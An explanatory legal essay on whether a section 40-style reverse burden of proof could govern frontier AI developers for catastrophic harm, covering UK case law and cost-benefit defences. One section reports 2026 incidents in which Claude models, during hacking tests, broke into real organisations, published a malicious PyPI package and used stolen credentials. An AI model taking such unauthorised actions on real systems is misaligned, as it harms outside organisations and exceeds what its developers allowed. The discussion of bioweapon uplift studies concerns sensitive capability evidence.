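# What a reverse burden of proof like section 40 could and could not achieve for catastrophic AI harm

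## What section 40 does and why it is discussed for AI

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is a British rule about who must prove what in a criminal trial. The Act gives employers and other businesses broad safety duties, most of which require only what is "reasonably practicable". When a business is tried for breaching one of these duties, section 40 makes the business prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The prosecutor ordinarily has to prove the whole case, so lawyers call a rule like section 40 a reverse onus, or reverse burden of proof.

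Prosecutors have used the rule against plant-hire firms and care homes. Its effect would be much less clear if a legislature extended it to frontier developers and catastrophic harm. Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Catastrophic harm means mass death or damage on a comparable scale, including irreversible harm. A developer on trial under such a rule would have to show that it had adopted every safeguard the law could reasonably demand. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, safety training, security, monitoring or delayed release.

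### The text and the order of proof

Section 40 applies only to criminal cases about duties to act as far as is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", or by the "best practicable means". It moves the burden of proof on that question from the prosecution to the accused. Where the duty was to do what was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Parallel wording covers the other two kinds of duty.

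These qualifications differ in how much they demand, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, explains in its guide for inspectors, *Proving the offence*. If the duty is to do what is "practicable", the duty-holder (the person or company under the duty) must do whatever current knowledge and invention allow, regardless of cost. "Reasonably practicable" is less strict, because the duty-holder may weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may forgo the precaution if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

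Section 33 of the Act, not section 40, creates the offences. Section 40 applies only to duties with one of the three qualifications. An employee's duty under section 7 to take reasonable care at work has none of them, so the prosecutor must prove the lack of care.

A trial under section 40 has two stages of proof. The prosecutor must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused owed the duty and that the business exposed someone to a risk (since *R v Chargot* in 2008, proof of a risk is enough). The prosecutor can fail at this stage. In the leading case, which the case note *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* quotes, the Court of Appeal held that proof of these matters "is not a formality", because the cause of an accident may be unknown or open to argument. If the prosecutor succeeds, the accused must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The accused has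 to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, which is also the standard for a claimant in a civil lawsuit.

In principle, the prosecutor could stop after the first stage and wait for the accused to respond. HSE advises its inspectors instead to present evidence early about what the accused could reasonably have done ("advance rebuttal"), because they may not be able to do so once the prosecution closes its case. The evidence matters again at sentencing, when the court may consider how far short of the standard the accused fell. So under a reverse onus the prosecutor still needs a view about which precautions were missing, but the accused loses if the evidence about them is evenly balanced.

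The rule drew objections almost at once. Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, records an MP asking the government to amend section 40 and put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that the section was there to put the burden of proof beyond doubt and that defendants would already have considered, as part of their statutory duty, what means were practicable to protect others. On his account, the proof at trial would come from work the business should have done anyway.

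### Legal and evidential burdens

Section 40 imposes a legal burden of proof, which is heavier than an evidential burden. A party with a legal burden must persuade the court of a matter and loses if the court is left undecided. A party with an evidential burden need only produce enough evidence to make the matter a live issue, and the other side must then disprove it. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, point out that self-defence carries an evidential burden. If a person on trial for assault offers some evidence of self-defence, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not self-defence.

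The difference matters when a jury is undecided. Suppose a frontier developer is on trial and the prosecutor has proved the duty and the risk. The only dispute left is whether another two months of testing before release was reasonably practicable. Experts for each side disagree, and the jurors cannot decide.

If the developer bore only an evidential burden, its expert's testimony would be enough to raise the issue, and the prosecutor would then have to make the jurors sure that the extra testing was reasonably practicable. The jurors are not sure, so they would have to acquit. Section 40 instead requires the developer to persuade them that the extra testing was not reasonably practicable, and since it has not done so, they must convict on the same evidence.

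The choice between the two burdens therefore decides only some cases. The developer loses under either rule if the jurors are sure that it could reasonably have done more, and wins under either if they think it more likely than not that it could not. The rules give different verdicts only when the jurors have a real doubt about the developer's guilt but the developer has not shown that it probably could have done no more. The judges in *Davies* were concerned that a defendant in this position "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists", in a passage that the Court of Appeal reproduced in *R v AH Ltd* (2021).

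### The duties and the penalties

Section 40 matters only because of the duties it applies to. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of employees at work. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, people outside the workforce whom it may affect are not exposed to health or safety risks. In *AH Ltd*, a section 3 case, a nursing-home resident died in 2015 of burns from scalding bath water, and the prosecution alleged that the company had failed to protect residents from that risk. Of the three duties described here, section 3 is the closest model for catastrophic AI harm, because most victims would be neither the developer's employees nor its customers.

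Section 6 applies to those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe while someone at work is using or maintaining it. They must also do the testing this requires and provide adequate information about safe use. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research necessary to discover risks. These duties do not cover a risk that arises only in circumstances nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

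Section 6 may already apply to some AI. In 2018 the government told Parliament that it covers artificial intelligence and machine learning software, and that designers and suppliers must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation that works on technology regulation, quotes the government's answer in full in its submission to a parliamentary inquiry on AI. If the government is right, section 40 already applies to one narrow duty on AI suppliers, which concerns the safety of a product while people use it at work. That duty would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen at home.

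The maximum penalties are the same for all three duties. Under Schedule 3A to the Act, a person convicted in the Crown Court of breaching any of sections 2 to 6 faces up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. If a company commits the offence with a director's or manager's consent or connivance, or through their neglect, section 37 makes that person guilty too, and liable to imprisonment. Actual sentences have mostly been modest. The average fine was £110,000 per conviction in 2019/20, up from £27,000 five years earlier, according to Green and Moody. Seven prosecutions that year ended in fines of £1 million or more, and about 8% of convictions led to immediate custody.

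### Why the courts upheld the legal burden

It was once unclear whether section 40 meant what it appears to mean. One Crown Court ruling, which the law firm CMS describes in *Health and safety prosecutions*, read it as requiring only enough evidence to raise the issue. In *R v Davies* (2002), a case about a subcontractor crushed to death by a reversing digger, the Court of Appeal settled that the section imposes a legal burden and held that this was justified, necessary and proportionate. The judgment in *AH Ltd* sets out the reasons. The Act is regulatory and exists to protect people, and those who choose to do business in a regulated field accept its controls. The prosecutor still has to prove the duty and the breach of the safety standard. The accused knows the facts it relies on, so they should not be hard to prove. If the burden were merely evidential, the trial would focus on what the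 authority thought should have been done instead of what the defendant did or ought to have done, and in complicated cases the prosecutor might struggle because only the defendant had the relevant expertise. Lastly, the defendant did not face prison. Parliament added imprisonment in 2008, so that last reason no longer applies. But later that year the House of Lords, then the highest court, approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, and Lord Hope held that the heavier penalty did not make the burden disproportionate. In *AH Ltd* the Court of Appeal treated that approval as binding and refused permission to appeal.

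### Why people concerned with AI look to this model

Two of the reasons in *Davies* fit frontier AI rather well. The first is that the defendant has the information. Lord Justice Tuckey, who gave the judgment, observed that in cases involving state-of-the-art technology or complicated processes, the defendant will be "the only person who really knows when and what he has done" about the risk, as CMS quotes him in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*. A frontier developer is in much the same position. It holds the test results and the logs, and its staff know which safeguards they considered and why they dropped some of them.

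Writers on AI liability already treat such records as central evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that safety logs and risk assessments create a duty to act on them, and that a developer's choice between brittle and robust safeguards is concrete evidence of whether it took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which deals with American negligence law, argues that the accepted standard for a frontier developer is to keep comprehensive documentation of its testing and safety measures, and to have a plan to halt development or deployment if a system proves unacceptably risky. It found that many developers did not appear to have such a plan, at least not a public one. When the prosecutor has to prove what the developer could have done, missing records weaken the prosecution's case. Under a reverse onus they would weaken the defence instead, which gives the developer a reason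 to write things down before anything goes wrong.

Counsel for the company in *AH Ltd* made a fair reply to this. He argued that inspectors have wide powers to investigate, as the volume of prosecution material in that case showed. He added that both sides call expert witnesses in virtually every such trial, so a prosecutor who bore the burden would not inevitably fail. The Court of Appeal did not examine the argument in detail because it considered itself bound. For AI, the reply seems strongest for documents, which a regulator with similar powers could demand. It is weaker for expertise if the people best able to judge whether another safeguard was workable work for the accused or one of its few rivals.

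The *Davies* reasoning also rests on the assumption that a court can tell whether a further precaution would have helped, which may not hold for AI. A plant-hire firm can say what it did about reversing vehicles, and a jury can judge fairly easily whether a banksman (someone to guide the driver) would have helped. An AI developer can also say what it did, but nobody, including the developer, may know whether a further safeguard would have reduced the risk from a new model. In that case the burden falls on the party with the best access to the evidence, but the evidence may be poor.

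The other reason that fits is choice. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope compared two earlier cases (the passage is reproduced in the blog post *Don't mention rights*, 2008). A legal burden on a person caught carrying drugs undermined the presumption of innocence, because that person might not know what was in the bag. Dealers charged with trade mark offences were different, because a court could expect them to take some care about where their goods came from. Lord Hope grouped employers with the dealers, because employers could reasonably accept the Act's principles and have the means to meet them. A company that spends heavily to train a frontier model looks much more like the dealers than the person carrying drugs.

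Apart from its effect on trials, the model is attractive because it can adapt to new technology. Detailed technical rules go out of date, and in AI they can do so within months. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable does not specify a technique, so what it requires can change as safeguards improve. Carnegie UK made a similar argument in 2022, calling the 1974 Act "futureproofed" because it focuses on outcomes and on a company's systems and processes rather than on the underlying technology. It proposed the Act as the baseline for regulating AI, with existing regulators in each sector keeping the lead. It wanted the onus "firmly on the regulated industries" to build in risk assessment and safety testing.

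The submission endorses the general approach, but reading it as support for a new reverse onus would go too far. It does not mention section 40, and it uses "onus" in the everyday sense of responsibility. Its examples come from ordinary industrial and workplace uses of AI. It also presents avoiding the need for AI-specific legislation as one advantage of relying on the 1974 Act, and a criminal rule written for frontier developers and catastrophic harm would be such legislation.

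No law in force appears to place a burden like section 40's on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, and it is not clear that anyone has proposed one in those terms. The nearest idea is to require proof of safety before release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governance of frontier models "must place the responsibility of demonstrating safety cases on developers". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This too would require the developer to do the persuading, but section 40 applies only after a prosecutor has brought a charge, and a defendant who fails to persuade the court is convicted.

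British law already combines safety cases with section 40's reverse burden of proof in at least one dangerous industry. According to the official notes to the section, the 2015 regulations on safety cases for offshore installations apply section 40. The 2014 regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms also apply it, as do the 2015 regulations on major accident hazards, with modifications.

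## What a prosecutor would still have to prove

The offshore, genetic-modification and major-hazard regulations all create duties, and section 40 only determines who must prove one part of a case about those duties. A similar rule for AI would also need a duty to apply to. If a frontier developer owed no relevant duty, or the prosecutor could not prove that it had exposed anyone to a real risk, the developer could stay silent and the court would have to acquit it.

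These two points are rarely disputed in building-site cases, since a construction company clearly owes its drivers a duty and a heavy vehicle can crush someone. Both are open to argument when the defendant has trained a language model and the feared harm is a pandemic that has not happened.

### Whether AI developers already owe a duty

Section 3 is the more promising of the existing duties. A frontier developer with staff in Britain is an employer, and its business is training, testing and selling access to models. The section's wording does not limit its protection to people nearby or to harm from physical machinery, and HSE calls its scope "very broad". Read literally, the section could protect someone who caught a disease that a customer had made with a model's help. No court appears to have tested that reading.

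The prosecutor would have to connect the risk to the way the developer ran its business. The nearest precedent, a case involving the waste company Veolia, helps only partly. Veolia had sent two men to pick litter beside a dual carriageway, where a lorry hit their van and killed one of them. Veolia argued that the risk came from a stranger's bad driving, which it could not control. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* reports that the judges rejected this because the danger plainly came from the work. A developer would similarly argue that the risk comes from the criminal who misuses its model, and the Veolia ruling suggests that this is not a complete answer. But Veolia had put the victims beside the traffic, whereas a developer supplies a tool to the person who harms them. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that difference matters.

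A prosecution over a publicly released model would be an unusual case for HSE to take on, although its policy, guidance and statement on AI do not prevent one. HSE's policy on section 3 is to take account of what other regulators do and to give less priority to areas outside its own programmes. Its guidance for inspectors, *Investigation*, names major hazards and construction as areas to put first. Its January 2026 statement on AI describes a role centred on workplaces and on machinery and products for use at work, although it adds a general line about protecting people and places. The statement also says that health and safety law applies whatever the technology, and HSE plans new guidance on AI in 2026/27.

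The government's 2018 answer to Parliament, HL8200, supports the use of section 6. The question, as Parallel Parliament records it, was about three uses of AI software at work: controlling physical things, designing articles, and supporting human decisions that affect health and safety. The government replied in general terms, without addressing the three uses separately or setting out a testing regime for any of them.

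They are not equally easy. Software that steers a robot arm is part of a machine, and the Act's definition of an article for use at work covers plant and its components. A general-purpose chatbot that an engineer consults about a pressure valve is much further from that definition. A minister's answer does not bind a court, so it is still uncertain whether a frontier model on its own is an "article" at all. And even if it is, the limit to use at work remains. The section would cover a laboratory assistant program that gave staff lethal instructions, but not most of the catastrophes people worry about. (The section also applies to importers, which matters for foreign developers.)

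A legislature that wanted a reverse onus for catastrophic AI harm would therefore be wise to write a new duty. It could require a developer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its development, testing, use or supply of a model does not expose anyone to a material risk of catastrophic harm, including through misuse by others. Each part of this wording settles something that sections 3 and 6 leave open. "Testing" and "use" cover unreleased models. "Misuse by others" deals with the argument that Veolia lost. "Catastrophic harm" would need a definition that includes, say, the destruction of a power grid, because sections 2 and 3 cover only health, safety and welfare. Without "reasonably practicable", section 40 would not apply. The drafter would still have to say who counts as the developer when one company trains a model, another alters it and a third runs it for customers.

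### What the courts mean by risk

If the developer owes a duty, the prosecutor must next prove a risk. In the leading case, *Chargot*, Shaun Riley died in 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. They did find that he had not been wearing a seat belt, and that nobody had provided training or safety helmets or carried out risk assessments. A jury convicted two companies and a director.

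The defendants argued on appeal that the prosecutor should have had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. The House of Lords disagreed. The Act required the companies to achieve a result, safety, and the prosecutor only had to prove that they had not achieved it.

As in *Chargot*, a prosecutor in an AI case could leave unexplained how the harm happened, provided there was a risk and it came from the developer's activities. That would help considerably, because it may be impossible to say why a model behaved as it did.

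Lord Hope, who gave the main speech, limited the law to "material" risks, excluding trivial or fanciful ones. He approved *R v Porter*, decided earlier in 2008, in which the Court of Appeal overturned a headmaster's conviction. A three-year-old boy had jumped from some playground steps at the private school, injured his head, caught MRSA in hospital and died. The case note *Regina v Porter* quotes Lord Justice Moses, who accepted that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones but listed things a jury must consider. Children had gone up and down the steps countless times without a recorded accident, which he thought "highly relevant". Nobody had found anything wrong with the steps, and the playground's other jumping places had caused no trouble.

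A year later, in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal had to decide how strictly to read the word "material". A nine-year-old boy had leaned through the gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the far side of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against EGS, the small company that had installed the electrical parts, because he thought the prosecutor had to prove a foreseeable risk and a connection between the company's conduct and the accident.

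The appeal judges said he was wrong on both points. The offence does not require the company to have caused the accident, so the prosecutor had only to prove that EGS exposed people to a risk. The prosecutor also did not have to prove that a reasonable company would have noticed the danger. Lord Hope had suggested as much in *Chargot*, but the judges read his words as a practical aid to deciding whether a risk is more than trivial or fanciful. They described a risk as "a present potential danger", which may exist whether or not anyone appreciates it. The gap could therefore still be a hazard even though EGS's director had seen it and not recognised it as one. Whether a particular risk is trivial or fanciful is mainly for the jury to decide.

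*R v Tangerine Confectionery*, which the Court of Appeal decided together with Veolia's appeal in 2011, moved the law slightly in the defendant's favour. A worker at a sweet factory had climbed into a machine to clear a blockage, and it restarted and killed him. Tangerine said it could not have foreseen that he would go in without isolating the machine first. The judges accepted that foreseeability is relevant to whether a risk exists. But they asked whether someone could foresee the general kind of danger, here getting caught in the machine, rather than this particular accident. Lord Justice Hughes added that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

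McManus and Balysz (2011), in *Sweet tangerine*, called this a softening in technical terms and doubted that it would change the outcome of most cases. It does leave some tension with *EGS*. The best reconciliation is probably that the prosecutor need not prove that anyone should have foreseen the danger, but jurors may consider whether anyone could have foreseen it when they decide if it was real. Veal, who acted as a solicitor in the two 2011 appeals, concluded in *Controlled risks* that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, and then asked how many risks really are unforeseeable.

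Few frontier AI developers could credibly say that the danger was unimaginable, at least when it is described in general terms, because they test their models for hacking ability and for help with biological weapons, and they publish the results. A developer could still argue that its tests found little danger, and that argument would be harder to resolve at trial.

### When the prosecutor must name the fault

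Under *Chargot*, the prosecutor must still give details in some cases. Lord Hope drew two distinctions that would matter a good deal for AI, and the Court of Appeal quoted both in *EGS*.

Part of what a prosecutor must prove depends on whether anybody has been hurt. Lord Hope said that when a worker is injured at work, the injury itself is evidence of a breach, since without one there would have been no accident. If the alleged risk has injured nobody, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove how the defendant breached its duty. Such cases do succeed. In the early 1990s a prosecutor took the trustees of the Science Museum in London to court because the water in cooling towers on one of their buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The prosecutor could identify the source of the risk, and the Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was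 enough, even though nobody had caught the disease.

Even an injury may not be enough under section 3. Lord Hope warned that the prosecutor may have to prove how the injured person was liable to be affected by the defendant's business. This was easy in *Chargot*, where the victim was driving a truck on the defendants' site. It would be harder if a thousand people died of an engineered virus, because the deaths would prove only that somebody made and released it. To connect them to a developer, the prosecutor would need chat logs, a seized computer or a confession showing that a language model helped and which company's model it was.

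Lord Hope also distinguished the duties by how Parliament worded them. Sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result and leave the employer to choose the means, so the prosecutor does not have to name the missing precaution. Sections 4 to 6 set out more particular measures, and a prosecutor who relies on them must identify what the defendant failed to do. If section 6 applies to AI software, a prosecutor would have to say which test the supplier should have run or which warning it should have given. Section 40 would still require the supplier to prove that this was not reasonably practicable, but the prosecutor would lose the advantage that *Chargot* gives.

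The drafter of an AI duty therefore has to choose between requiring specific steps and requiring developers to prevent a result. A duty to carry out listed tests and publish a safety plan is easy to understand and prosecute, because whether a company ran a test is a simple question of fact. But a company could complete the whole list and still release something dangerous. A duty to prevent a result covers dangers the list left out, which is valuable when the technology changes every few months, but it gives the developer little warning of what a jury will expect.

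A prosecutor gets the full benefit of *Chargot* only if the duty prescribes a result and someone has already come to harm. In a case brought before any harm, the prosecutor has to specify the danger and the failure, whether or not the duty prescribes a result. The reverse onus would still matter, but much of the technical argument would come earlier, while the prosecutor still bore the burden of proof.

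### The Claude incidents of 2026

The clearest recent example of a developer's activities affecting outsiders comes from safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In August the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. In each exercise, the model had to find data hidden on a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

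Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

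If section 3, or something like it, applied to these tests, several of the obvious defences would fail at this stage. Another company had built the test environment, but the duties under sections 2 and 3 are non-delegable, as Veal notes, and two businesses can owe them at once. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe, but after *EGS* the prosecutor would not have to prove that the company appreciated the danger.

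The explanation for the models' behaviour would not matter much either. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. By September it had changed its mind. It described the models as reckless and as biased in how they read the evidence that they were on the real internet, and it could not find a single root cause in their training. A jury would not have to resolve any of this, just as the jury in *Chargot* convicted without knowing why the truck tipped over.

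Section 3 covers only risks to "health or safety", so the prosecutor would have to show that somebody could have been physically hurt. Anthropic reported stolen credentials, exposed data and deleted records, but no injuries. Those harms may well be offences under other laws.

There is a respectable argument that somebody could have been injured. After *Tangerine*, the question is whether injury was possible, and what actually happened does not settle it. Mythos 5 did not choose who would install its package. Anthropic acknowledged that the package affected any system that ran it, and hospitals and factories also run Python software. Later tests suggest that the behaviour was not a one-off. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment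 and security efforts* (2026) records that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access.

The defence would also have strong evidence. The first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and only six led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. PyPI's own security systems removed the package. The models used basic techniques and kept to the exercise they had been set, and no one has reported that any system they entered controlled anything that could injure someone.

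On these facts the prosecutor would probably fail to prove a risk to health or safety beyond reasonable doubt, but fairly ordinary evidence could change that. If one of the 15 systems had belonged to a hospital, or if the 9,000 scanned targets had included the controls of a chemical plant, a jury could easily find that the risk was real. To prove a material risk of *catastrophic* harm, the prosecutor would have to go much further and show that a model that behaved this way could also have caused mass death if it had reached the wrong system. The incidents provide considerable evidence of how the models tend to act, but little evidence that they could cause harm on that scale.

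### Help with biological weapons

Nobody disputes that biological weapons would harm health, but people do dispute whether the model makes any difference. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to teach themselves the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the ordinary internet, and the other half also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials they needed.

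Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

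A defence expert would cite the first of those results, and a prosecution expert would reply that the trial was too small to be very reassuring. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are well over a year old. All the participants were novices, so the trial did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

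*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer, on biology questions and coding tasks with possible military as well as peaceful uses. It found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though AI made no clear difference on one long-form virology test. The laboratory trial's different result is compatible with this, because a model can help someone answer a hard question about a virus without giving them the manual skill to keep cells alive for a week, and a weapon requires both. The laboratory trial's YouTube ratings fit this explanation, since participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

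A conviction would be hard to justify on these two studies alone. In the laboratory trial, the estimated probability that AI helps with a typical task was 85.5%, which is plenty for a cautious policymaker but too low to make a jury sure.

A prosecutor would probably rely more on what the developer had said about its own model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, the company treated it as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Detecting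 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also provides evidence of demand, since biological misuse is one of seven areas in which it describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

A threshold finding of this sort is strong evidence of danger but does not prove it, because a company may sensibly treat a model as having reached a threshold when it cannot rule that out. The developer would also point out that customers get the model with its safeguards on. If those safeguards reduced the risk to a trivial level, the prosecutor's case would fail before the reverse burden applied.

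### Is a small chance of an enormous harm "material"?

The cases leave it unclear what a jury should do if, after hearing all this, it concludes that the model probably adds very little to the danger, but that the danger is a pandemic. Riley's truck, the gate and the sweet machine could each kill one person or perhaps a few, in ways that are easy to picture.

A prosecutor could argue that the risk is material rather than trivial because the size of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, it adds ten expected deaths a year. A factory machine with a one in a thousand chance of killing a worker each year adds only a thousandth of an expected death, and no court would call that risk trivial. The prosecutor could also point out that the judges speak of the possibility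 of danger and the possibility of injury, and a possibility does not have to be likely.

On this view, a clean record would count for less than it did in *Porter*. Thousands of safe journeys up and down the same steps are good evidence that the steps are safe, but five years without an AI catastrophe are very weak evidence by comparison. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, five years without one would rule out only a chance above about 45% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. And the chance is unlikely to be constant, because the models keep getting more capable.

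The opposing argument is that although a pandemic could never be trivial, a particular account of how a model would cause one might still be "fanciful", and a toll of ten million deaths does not make that account any more likely. The figure of one in a million in the example above is invented. The true figure could be a thousand times smaller, or zero, and nobody has the data to say. If a large enough imagined harm were sufficient, the prosecutor could satisfy this part of the test against almost any developer. Lord Hope said in *Chargot* that the law does not aim to create an environment entirely free of risk.

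The Science Museum case also gives the defence an argument. The bacteria were in the towers and everyone knew they could kill, so the only uncertainty was whether they would reach anybody. With an AI model, experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. If a risk is a danger that actually exists, as the judges in *EGS* held, then expert disagreement about whether the danger exists is not itself a risk and looks more like reasonable doubt.

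The second argument seems the better one while the only evidence is that experts are worried. It becomes much weaker once somebody has shown that a particular model can give a particular kind of person real help with a particular step towards a weapon. The hazard then exists, as it did in the Science Museum's cooling tower, and the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will use it. The museum's trustees were convicted despite that kind of uncertainty. So a jury could properly find a material risk in a model if its developer had good test results showing such help and released it with weak safeguards. A jury would find it much harder to do so for a catastrophe in which a model escapes human control, because the route to mass death is still mostly a matter of argument.

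Rather than leave this to juries, a legislature could provide that a low probability does not by itself make a risk of catastrophic harm fanciful, or that a model which passes a stated capability test counts as posing a material risk. The second option would make trials far simpler, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid careful testing. Although records of its precautions help a developer's defence, records of what its model can do help the prosecutor prove the risk. A company that never ran the test, or ran an easy one, would be harder to bring to trial than one that tested carefully and recorded the results. To prevent this, the law would have to make the testing compulsory or let someone other than the developer do it.

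## What the developer would have to prove

Once the prosecutor has proved the duty and a material risk, the developer must persuade the jury that it could not reasonably have done more. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE suggested that the operator of a site with major accident hazards could make this case by answering two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", risk specialists' name for the level of risk this test leaves.) HSE has since withdrawn the document, but the two questions still describe the defence well.

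The answer to the first question is a list of further precautions, which for a frontier model might include stricter misuse filters, two more months of testing, tighter security and release to vetted customers only. Omitting a precaution would not help the developer much, because the prosecutor's expert could tell the jury about it. But the list need not include every conceivable measure, because HSE accepts that the law does not demand them all.

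To answer the second question, the developer must show what each precaution would have cost, how much risk it would have removed, and that the cost was grossly disproportionate to that reduction. It must also compare the precautions fairly. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also now withdrawn, told inspectors to measure every option, or combination of options, from the same starting point. Suppose two independent filters would each block half of all dangerous requests. With one already running, the other would block only a further quarter of the original total. A developer that used neither filter could not dismiss each one by assuming the other was in place.

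### The test in *Edwards*

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil case. Joseph Edwards was working in a coal mine when part of the side of an underground roadway, where the rock had a hidden flaw, fell and killed him. The Board argued that having to support this roadway would mean having to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. It lost because only the roadways that needed support were relevant, and it had not worked out the risk and the cost for those.

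Lord Justice Asquith described the calculation that the mine owner should have made, in a passage that HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must do this before the accident. A jury would therefore have to judge an AI developer's decision as things stood at release, and a calculation made then would be much more persuasive than one that the developer's lawyers commissioned for the trial.

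In 2009 Lady Justice Smith said that "quantum of risk" must include the gravity of the harm as well as its likelihood. The case involved claims from knitting workers deafened by factory noise, but the point matters more for catastrophes, because even a small chance of killing thousands of people can justify a large expense.

The test also favours precaution. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will take a measure, even one that costs more than it is worth, unless the disproportion is gross. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large that disproportion must be, and HSE has no formula for it, but it does report some rules of thumb. Its nuclear specialists started from a cost-to-benefit factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and used 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The withdrawn guidance for other major hazards set the factor at 10 or more for risks bordering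 on unacceptable. With a factor of 10, a developer can refuse a precaution only if it costs more than ten times the value of the harm it would prevent.

### What HSE accepts as a cost

For most workplaces, HSE accepts common sense and established good practice. It considers a formal cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the risk and the sacrifice in money, more useful where a new technology could have serious consequences. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), include the advice that "novel situations usually need quantification". A frontier developer should therefore expect to have to quantify the risk and the sacrifice.

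The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft published by the same operators' association, UKOPA, sets out HSE's view of which costs and benefits count. The duty-holder may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, training people to use it, and any business lost as a result. For a misuse filter, that would cover engineers' time, computing power and the business lost when customers leave because the filter refuses harmless requests. The duty-holder must deduct any savings and may not use the price of a deluxe version when a plain one would do. As benefits, it must count every reduction in risk to workers and the public, including the risk of illness and injury, and it may add avoided costs such as those of evacuation.

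HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole defence. The duty-holder cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk or to do less than good practice, which HSE treats as the minimum. HSE also expects the duty-holder to repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions. If some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the limit but less than three times the limit is not convincing evidence that the measure was unreasonable.

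The lawyers Elliott and Appleby quote a 1999 ruling, *R v Howe*, that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the care it must take. A start-up therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it lacked the money for a precaution, and a prosecutor could not demand more of a large developer just because it can afford more.

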